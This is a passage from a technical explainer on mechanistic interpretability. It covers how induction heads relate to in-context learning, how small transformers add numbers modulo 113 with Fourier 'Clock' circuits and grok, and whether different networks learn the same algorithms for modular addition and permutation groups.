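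For the large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. The team had no ablations for them and at most 15 snapshots from each training run, so two changes could appear simultaneous without being very close in time. A plausible common cause was that the models learned at this point to compose heads in general, with induction heads as only one result. The examples of abstract behaviour were suggestive but few. For instance, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the test for induction on random tokens and also attended to the matching word in translations between English, French and German.

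### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

The phrase "in-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which the model continues a prompt that gives a few examples of a task. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose output encodes the task. Adding this output to the model's activations on another prompt makes the model carry out the task there. Some of these heads showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

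In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads seemed to reduce few-shot accuracy, but the comparison was confounded because heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. When they removed induction heads but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

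The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this difference more than function-vector heads did. The two papers measure different abilities, so they disagree less than they seem to. They still conflict somewhat over small models, since below 160 million parameters neither kind of head affected the loss difference clearly more than random heads did.

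Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. They speculated that learning induction makes it easier to learn the more complex mechanism.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained one 1-billion-parameter model normally and a second without any loss on tokens that an induction head could predict, which were 31.7 per cent of the total. The second model was 66 per cent less accurate at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever gave more than 80 per cent of its attention to the token that induction would pick out, compared with 12 in the normal model, and there was no abrupt change during its training.

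The altered model was almost as good at few-shot learning as the normal one. Over 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5 per cent accuracy, against 20.6 for the normal model. When Şahin and colleagues also removed examples that happened to share the correct answer, the altered model did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1. Masking the same number of tokens at random left copying intact, so the lost training signal alone doesn't explain the drop in copying. But these accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses only one training run of each kind. The altered model also kept some ability to copy, so the experiment can't rule out that weak induction heads helped few-shot learning develop. It does show that few-shot learning can develop without the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues described.

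Induction heads remain important where the text repeats. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of removing induction heads grows with a token's position in the text, while the effect of removing function-vector heads largely levels off. It also found that models rely more on induction heads when they gain layers during training or apply the same layers repeatedly.

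The original hypothesis is therefore too broad as a claim about in-context learning. Good evidence supports a narrower version, that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to exploit repetition and that repetition is common enough in ordinary text to dominate the loss-based measure.

### One behaviour, several mechanisms

A head can pass the behavioural test without using a previous-token head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second algorithm, which relies on positions and query composition. Suppose the first "urs" is at position 7 and the second is at position 41. A head in an earlier layer attends from position 41 to the first "urs" and copies the embedding for position 7. The induction head's query weights then turn this into the embedding for position 8, so the head attends to position 8, where "ley" is. Researchers call this pointer arithmetic. It requires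 positional information in the residual stream. GPT-2 has this, but Anthropic's models add positions only when they compute queries and keys, so the algorithm isn't available to them.

The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* says that people often conflate the two definitions. Researchers established the two-head mechanism in small attention-only models. In a large model, a high score on repeated random tokens shows what a head does on those tokens, but the circuit behind that behavior could involve many more than two heads.

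Heads with high scores also differ from one another. Saanum (2025) looked at cases in Qwen2.5-1.5B where the current token had appeared several times before, followed by different tokens. Some induction heads preferred the token that had followed it most recently, others preferred the one that had followed it first, and some used the token before the current one to choose among the candidates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B, with a score of 0.94, is nearly inactive on generic text.

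*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them. The method worked less well when it scored heads only by where they attend and ignored what they write. The paper also found signs of compensation in a 160-million-parameter model, where some heads became stronger at induction as others became weaker. In a 14-million-parameter model, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. If heads can compensate for one another, removing one at a time may understate their joint importance.

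### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer has to grow with the length of its input to do what an induction head does. Their proof uses sequences of the form

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

in which each $f$ is 0 or 1, and every $e$ is 0 except for one, which is "?". The correct output at the end is the $f$ that follows the earlier "?".

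Suppose Alice knows all the $f$ values and Bob knows where the earlier "?" is. In a single layer, each position's contribution to a head's output depends only on its own token, so Alice can add up her tokens' contributions without knowing Bob's and send him the totals. Bob adds his own and works out the answer. Since he might need any of Alice's $k$ bits, her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Its length is proportional to $h \times m \times p$, the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision, so this product must grow in proportion to the sequence length. In a two-layer transformer, the number of heads and the dimension can stay constant while the precision grows only logarithmically.

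The argument doesn't hold if a key can depend on two neighbouring tokens, which is why the altered one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues could form induction heads. The theorem also only describes how model size must grow with context length. For a model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, the product of these three numbers is about 147,000, far more than a context of 2,048 tokens. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why ordinary one-layer models of that size fail to learn induction.

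*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proved that two layers with one head each, and no MLP, are enough for the basic task. Additional first-layer heads let the model match several preceding tokens instead of one. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) found, under an extra assumption, that a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer can't match on four or more tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proved that two-layer transformers not limited to that setting can match on any fixed number of tokens.

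In a harder version of the task, the model must find the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, then find what followed the earlier copy of that token, and so on. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proved that a one-layer attention-only transformer with $k$ heads can't do $k+1$ such lookups.

Other work addresses why induction appears suddenly. Wang and colleagues analysed a two-layer model that had to learn both induction and a simpler rule, copying the token two places before the present one. The model partly learned the simpler rule, made little progress on induction for a while, and then learned induction abruptly. One reason is that induction depends on the attention parameters to a higher order than the simpler rule does, which makes it slower to learn at first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*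 (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified model and task, training stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space. In the paper's experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

Şahin and colleagues report that Wang and Murfet (2026) were able to speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter language model by giving some tokens more or less weight during training.

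## How a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113

Researchers first explained induction heads in models with no MLP layers. The network that adds numbers modulo 113 has an MLP layer and can't do the task without it. Nanda and colleagues still worked out the network's algorithm, then used their understanding of it to study another abrupt change during training.

Nanda and colleagues trained this one-layer network, which has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, updating the weights once per epoch after a pass through all the training pairs. They also used weight decay, which at their settings (a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1) shrinks every weight by 0.1 per cent at each update. A weight therefore stays large only if the training data keep pushing it back up.

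The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 in transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks, and called it grokking. Tom Lieberum then reproduced it in a one-layer transformer and noticed surprising periodic patterns inside the trained network. Nanda and Lieberum first described the work publicly in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022).

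### Numbers as positions on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, on which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. For addition modulo 113, the dial has 113 marks. Adding $b$ to $a$ means turning the hand forward $b$ marks from mark $a$. If the hand passes the top of the dial, the count starts again, so finding the remainder takes no separate step.

The hand's position has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. At frequency $k$, the hand moves $k$ marks for each unit, so the angle for the number $a$ is $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Since 113 is prime, the hand visits every mark once before returning to the start, even when $k$ is greater than 1.

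Fourier analysis shows whether a list of numbers contains waves like these. Take one row of the embedding matrix, which has 113 entries, one per number. Any such list can be written as

$$x(a) = m + \sum_{k=1}^{56}\left[\,p_k\cos(w_k a) + q_k \sin(w_k a)\right].$$

The constant $m$ and the 56 pairs of coefficients make 113 numbers, so the new description loses no information. Frequencies above 56 add nothing, because frequency $113-k$ gives the same waves as $k$, apart from a sign. A random list contains some of every frequency, so if a trained matrix contains only a few, that pattern must come from training.

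### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network does the following at each of its chosen frequencies:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together and combine the products, using two identities from school trigonometry. Here $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$ are the angles for the two numbers, which add up to $w_k(a+b)$:
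$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute
$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$
The values of $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers stored in the weights, so this step is ordinary matrix multiplication.

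The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

A smaller modulus makes this easy to check by hand. Take $P = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, so that the sum is 9 and the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, while 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) = -0.22$, and the second gives $(-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) = 0.97$. These are the cosine and sine for the number 2. Step 3 then produces these scores:

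| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest at 1.00, but the runners-up score 0.62. Adding frequency 2 raises the right answer's score to 2.00 and lowers the next-highest score to 0.40, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer.

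A single frequency separates 113 possible answers much less well. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 marks make 112, one short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding this frequency removes the problem. An answer that is wrong by 16 still scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is negative.

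### How the network multiplies

Step 2 is the difficult one because the identities need products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, and a weight matrix can only add up multiples of its inputs.

Attention can supply some of them. At the equals sign, each head gives less than half a per cent of its attention to the equals sign itself and divides the rest between the two numbers. Let $A$ be the proportion that goes to $a$, and let $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ be what the head writes for each number. Its output is

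$$A\,v(a) + (1-A)\,v(b) = \tfrac12\left(v(a)+v(b)\right) + \left(A-\tfrac12\right)\left(v(a)-v(b)\right).$$

If $A$ depends on the numbers, the last term is a product. Nanda and colleagues could read this dependence from the weights because the query always comes from the equals sign, so each head's scores form a fixed list of 113 entries, one per number. A single wave explains between 92 and 99 per cent of the variance in each list. The resulting proportion $A$ is roughly $\tfrac12 + \alpha(\cos(w_k a) - \cos(w_k b))$, plus a similar term in sines. If the head also writes $\cos(w_k a)$, the last term becomes $\alpha(\cos(w_k a) - \cos(w_k b))^2$, which contains the product $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$.

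Two of the four heads work like this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two both attend according to frequency 42, but with opposite signs, and they write nearly the same output, so their products cancel and together they just copy the waves for both numbers to the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads make up for it.

The remaining products have to come from the MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain them, but not how ReLU produces them. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this for a simpler network that adds modulo 23 and has 512 ReLU neurons and no attention. After training it, they replaced ReLU with other functions. The network still got everything right with $x^2$, $x^4$ or the absolute value $|x|$, but with $x$ or $x^3$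 its accuracy fell to chance, about 4 per cent.

$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is the average of $x$ and $|x|$. The contributions from $x$ cancel out across the neurons, and $|x|$ has much the same effect as squaring. Squaring $\cos(w_k a) + \cos(w_k b)$ gives, among other terms, twice the product $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$ used in the first identity.

### Evidence from the weights

The six frequencies in the embedding gave the first clue, and the output weights are even cleaner. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the unembedding by the MLP output matrix to get a 113 × 512 matrix, $W_L = W_U W_{out}$, which converts neuron values directly into logits. $W_L$ leaves out the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP layer, but setting that part to zero didn't change the accuracy.

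A matrix of this shape could have a rank of up to 113. A Fourier transform over the answers showed that $W_L$ has a rank of about 10, with one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

$$W_L \approx \sum_{k}\left[\cos(w_k)\,u_k^{\top} + \sin(w_k)\,v_k^{\top}\right].$$

Here $\cos(w_k)$ is the list of 113 values $\cos(w_k c)$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are lists of 512 numbers, one for each neuron. The part of $W_L$ that the formula leaves out has a norm below 0.55 per cent of the norm of $W_L$.

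The formula allows a sharper test of the explanation. If the network uses the identities, the sum of the neuron values weighted by $u_k$ should be a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$. $W_L$ doesn't guarantee this, because it contains no information about what the neurons compute. For frequency 14, the two largest terms in the sum were the product of the two cosines (coefficient 44.6) and the product of the two sines (coefficient −43.6). The coefficients are almost equal in size and have opposite signs, as the identity requires. A multiple of $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ alone explained 93.2 per cent of the variance in the sum. The percentages for the other nine directions were slightly higher, up to 98.2 per cent.

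Most neurons depend mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing only the waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's value. For 44 of these neurons, that frequency is 14, and their columns in $W_L$ contain almost only that frequency. The paper doesn't describe what the other 79 do.

### Ablations

Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the network with the computations those parts perform according to the explanation. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the 113 possible answers gives a loss of 4.73.

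| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the parts of the neuron values that match $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions that $W_L$ reads | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
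| Replace all the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten directions that $W_L$ reads | 5.27 |

An approximation with only five fitted coefficients replaces about 1.4 million logits (113 for each of the 12,769 pairs) and accounts for 95 per cent of their variance.

Several of the replacements reduce the loss by more than half, but the improvement is tiny in absolute terms because the unmodified network already gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. These rows show that whatever the explanation leaves out doesn't help the network. The last row is stronger evidence for the explanation, because it shows that the network has no other way to get the answer.

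Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, passed similar tests with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies mostly differed between runs. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data, and concluded that every network that used weight decay and generalised had learned some version of the algorithm. But in one network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, two frequencies explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits. In networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) instead of weight decay, no small set of frequencies dominated the embeddings. Other researchers have since argued that some networks add in a different way, which the next section discusses.

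### What happens during grokking

The algorithm may form gradually even though test accuracy jumps suddenly. To find out when it forms, Nanda and colleagues turned two of the ablations into "progress measures" that they could apply at any point in training.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls once the Fourier circuit starts to produce good answers, even if another part of the network still outweighs it. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies. It is low when the network has memorised the training pairs, because the network can answer them without those frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

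| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network therefore builds most of the circuit during 8,000 epochs in which its training and test losses barely change. Test accuracy rises only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that were interfering with the circuit. The sum of the squared weights falls slowly while the circuit forms and sharply during cleanup.

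Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they can be calculated only after training. A version that takes the highest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies avoids this and gives broadly similar curves. Neither measure predicts when the jump will come. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each.

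Nanda and colleagues suggest that grokking depends on how much weight each of the two solutions needs. Memorising takes more weight with every additional training pair, while the Fourier circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are, so weight decay eventually favours the circuit if there are enough pairs. They present this as speculation, but their other experiments fit it fairly well. Without weight decay, the network never generalised and its excluded loss never rose. With weight decay, it generalised at once when trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, but with 10 or 20 per cent it still hadn't after 40,000 epochs. Networks adding modulo 53, which have far fewer pairs to memorise, needed a weight decay of 5 instead of 1.

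More recent work supports the idea of hidden progress. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 small ReLU networks to add modulo 31. During a period fixed in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent in each run while test accuracy climbed from zero to above 90 per cent. They also fitted new output weights to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs. With these weights, test accuracy reached 90 per cent more than 3,000 updates before it did with the network's own, so the neurons contained the necessary information well before the network's output weights could use it. However, their training method takes steps of a fixed length even when the gradient is small, which makes it easier for the weights to keep changing when the loss is flat.

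He and colleagues describe the early part of grokking differently from Nanda and colleagues. They trained their network on 75 per cent of the pairs modulo 23, and by the end of memorisation most neurons already had a dominant frequency, mixed with noise from other frequencies. They see the memorising solution as a messy version of the Fourier one, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer did not use the key frequencies during memorisation. The weights in He and colleagues' network were also still growing when it began to generalise, while the transformer's were shrinking. The two networks differ in architecture, modulus and amount of data, and nobody has shown which of these differences explains the disagreement.

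He and colleagues also noticed that their network got about 70 per cent of the test pairs right by memorising the training pairs. The network treats $a + b$ and $b + a$ identically, so it was right on any test pair whose reverse was in the training set and wrong on all the others.

### Why training finds waves

Nanda and colleagues could only speculate about why training produces a circuit that uses waves to add numbers. They favoured a "lottery ticket" explanation, in which the random starting weights contain faint traces of many possible circuits and training strengthens the useful ones.

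Morwani and colleagues had earlier studied wide networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. They proved that when weights of a given overall size put the right answer as far ahead of the wrong ones as possible, each neuron has a single frequency and the neurons together use every frequency. As Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out, this doesn't show when or how training reaches that solution.

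He and colleagues worked out a version of the lottery for individual neurons. At the start, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. For each frequency, let $\alpha$ and $\varphi$ be the size and phase of the wave in the neuron's input weights, and $\beta$ and $\psi$ those of the wave in its output weights. While the weights are still small, the sizes grow according to

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad D = 2\varphi - \psi,$$

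where $p$ is the modulus. The equations for one frequency contain nothing from any other, so the frequencies grow side by side. Each grows faster the larger it already is and the closer $D$ is to zero, and training also pushes $D$ towards zero. A small head start therefore compounds, until one frequency dominates the neuron.

The factor of two in $D$ comes from the squaring. When a neuron squares $\cos(w_k a + \varphi) + \cos(w_k b + \varphi)$, the result contains $\cos(w_k(a+b) + 2\varphi)$. If the output wave has a phase of $2\varphi$ as well, then multiplying the two gives

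$$\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + \tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b+c) + 4\varphi).$$

The algorithm needs the first term, which does not contain the phase $\varphi$. The second term is noise that depends on $\varphi$. In the trained network the phases are spread evenly around the circle, so this noise averages out over the neurons. Even in the ideal case, the logits also have incorrect peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, half as high as the one at the right answer. In the example with 5 and 4 modulo 7, these peaks are at 3 and 1. The network still answers correctly because the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the highest peak once the weights are large enough.

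The proofs assume squaring instead of ReLU, small starting weights, and training on every pair. The network trained by He et al. kept all 11 of its available frequencies, and in a test with a fixed number of neurons, using every frequency gave the lowest loss. But the transformer kept only 5 of its 56. The lottery explains why a neuron settles on one frequency, but not why a whole network would settle on so few.

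*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) examines the order in which the network learns frequencies. In their theory, which also assumes squaring and very small starting weights, all the neurons start dormant and become active in turn. Each new feature causes a sudden drop in the loss, and the network learns the frequencies with the largest coefficients first.

Both theories describe the weights in terms of waves because earlier researchers had found waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data instead. If $a$ is 3, the right answer is always $b + 3$ modulo 113, so the table that matches each $b$ to its answer is a matrix that shifts a list by three places. Every other value of $a$ has its own shift matrix. Shifting a wave only changes its phase, so the waves (written as complex numbers) are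 eigenvectors of all these matrices. Early in training, when the weights are small, the shift matrices dominate the equations for how the weights change, so the equations separate into one set per frequency.

In this account, weight decay acts as a threshold, and a neuron survives only if one of its frequencies grows faster than the decay shrinks it. Wang and colleagues tested this on networks in which a tenth of the training answers were random. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything, including the random answers, and got none of the test pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0005, it generalised well and did not memorise the random answers. Most of its neurons shrank to almost nothing, and the few that grew had nearly all their weight in one frequency. Doubling the weight decay to 0.001 stopped the network from learning at all.

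Without weight decay, a neuron does not always end up with a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves this for a network with one ReLU neuron. Suppose the neuron is active only for the pair 0 and 0, and lowers the logit of the right answer. Training then reduces its input until no pair activates it. Its gradient is then zero, so its weights stop changing, with their variation spread equally over all frequencies. Random starting weights lead to this outcome with nonzero probability. In a stronger version, developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron stays active forever but memorises only one pair. A single neuron can't learn the whole addition table, so these results don't contradict the theories about wide networks.

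## Whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm

The five networks that Nanda and colleagues studied all used waves to add, though mostly at different frequencies. Olah and colleagues had conjectured in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different networks, an idea now called universality. If so, an explanation of one small network should also apply to others. Modular addition looked like a good example until *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described networks that seemed to add in another way.

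### Adding by averaging

Zhong and colleagues named the Fourier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention so that every head always gave the two numbers equal weight. Attention then can't multiply the two embeddings together and passes on only their sum.

Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, whereas the Pizza averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. The table shows this for the four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, at frequency 1.

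| Pair | Average of the two points | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | (−0.56, −0.70) | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | (0.39, 0.49) | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | (−0.14, −0.17) | 0.22 |

All four averages lie on one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, and the network identifies the line closest to the average, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

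With $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$ as before, the coordinates of the average are

$$\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\,\sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}.$$

The average therefore points along half the angle of the answer, and sometimes in the opposite direction, because the first factor can be negative. Absolute values solve both problems. The function $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, so it doubles the angle and removes the sign, and a similar combination gives the sine. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The output weights then finish as in the Clock, which makes the logit for answer $c$

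$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the distance from the centre, which no later step removes. The right answer still scores highest, but only narrowly if the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, the information is lost. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8.

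Other frequencies make up for this because they arrange the numbers differently. The pair 3 and 6 has a factor of 0.22 at frequency 1, but 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3. Modulo 7, every pair of different numbers has these same three factors in some order, so a network using all three frequencies has no weak pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and it failed at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent (elsewhere the paper gives 99.7). The full network also had three weaker circles that worked best for nearly opposite pairs, and it answered every pair correctly.

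They also found the doubling step in the weights of a related network with no attention. One circle used 44 neurons, and the weighted sum of their outputs was close to $8\cos(2t+2)$, where $t$ is the angle of the average.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. If the network uses only their sum, the responses are identical and the measure is 1. Multiplication makes the responses differ, because the effect of changing one factor depends on the other.

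Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on $a-b$. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same $a-b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that $a-b$ largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm. A typical network with fixed attention scored 0.99 for gradient symmetricity and 0.17 for distance irrelevance, while one with ordinary attention scored 0.33 and 0.85.

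Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with a mixture of learned and constant attention. As the share of learned attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. After several tries, the researchers found a network of width 1,024 that used Pizza with ordinary attention. Their explanation is that extra width makes the MLP layer more capable but helps attention less, since each head still gives each token a single proportion.

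These results leave out many networks. Circular embeddings appeared in only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated curve, and the paper doesn't explain how they add.

A good fit to the Clock's formula isn't enough to identify a Clock, because the Clock's waves also explain 81 per cent of the variance in an ideal Pizza's logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reported that figure and therefore also measured distance irrelevance in its own networks, which add modulo 31. The values were between 0.976 and 0.990 for every learning rule and random seed. That rules out the Pizza, but it doesn't show that attention is multiplying, because Zhong and colleagues found very high values in networks that have no attention and take the two embeddings side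 by side.

### Combining permutations

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of operations that can follow one another. One operation must do nothing, and for each operation, the set must include one that undoes it. The rearrangements, or permutations, of a few objects also form a group, but the order of the operations matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the other order gives CAB. Five objects have 120 permutations, and the task is to identify the result of doing any two in a given order.

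Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks trained on this and other groups, mainly with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no attention. They proposed that the networks represent each operation as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices combines the operations. For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations. A permutation of five objects corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that rearranges a list.

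Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation and can split it into smaller ones called irreducible representations. No permutation changes a list of five equal numbers, and removing that direction leaves the 4 × 4 matrices of the "standard" representation. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, the proposed logit for answer $c$ is

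$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For rotations this is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case. For the 5 × 5 matrices, it counts how many objects $c$ puts in the same place as the right answer does.

In the paper's main network, the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The embedding matrices had a rank of 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 from the 4 × 4 matrices and one from the sign. Removing the part of the neuron values that matched the standard matrix of the combined permutation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But this part made up only 11 per cent of the variance in the relevant neurons, and the paper doesn't fully explain how ReLU multiplies matrices.

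In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few values, each shared by a class of permutations. One such class contains the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is. These form a smaller group, called a subgroup. The 24 that move this object to place 2 are one of the subgroup's cosets.

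One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether two permutations together move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first permutation takes the object in place 5 to some intermediate place, and the second brings an object from some intermediate place to place 1. The neuron adds one number for each:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation moves 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
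| Second permutation moves this place to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero only if the two intermediate places are the same, in which case the object ends up in place 1. A positive output therefore rules out place 1 as the final place. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so other neurons with the signs reversed have to cover those cases. The 25 combinations of starting and final place are enough to identify any permutation.

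More than 99 per cent of the neurons at least partly fitted the cosets of some subgroup, and removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both embeddings did no harm, as the account predicts, because a sum of zero stays zero. Reversing the sign of only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which makes sense if the negative sums also contain useful information.

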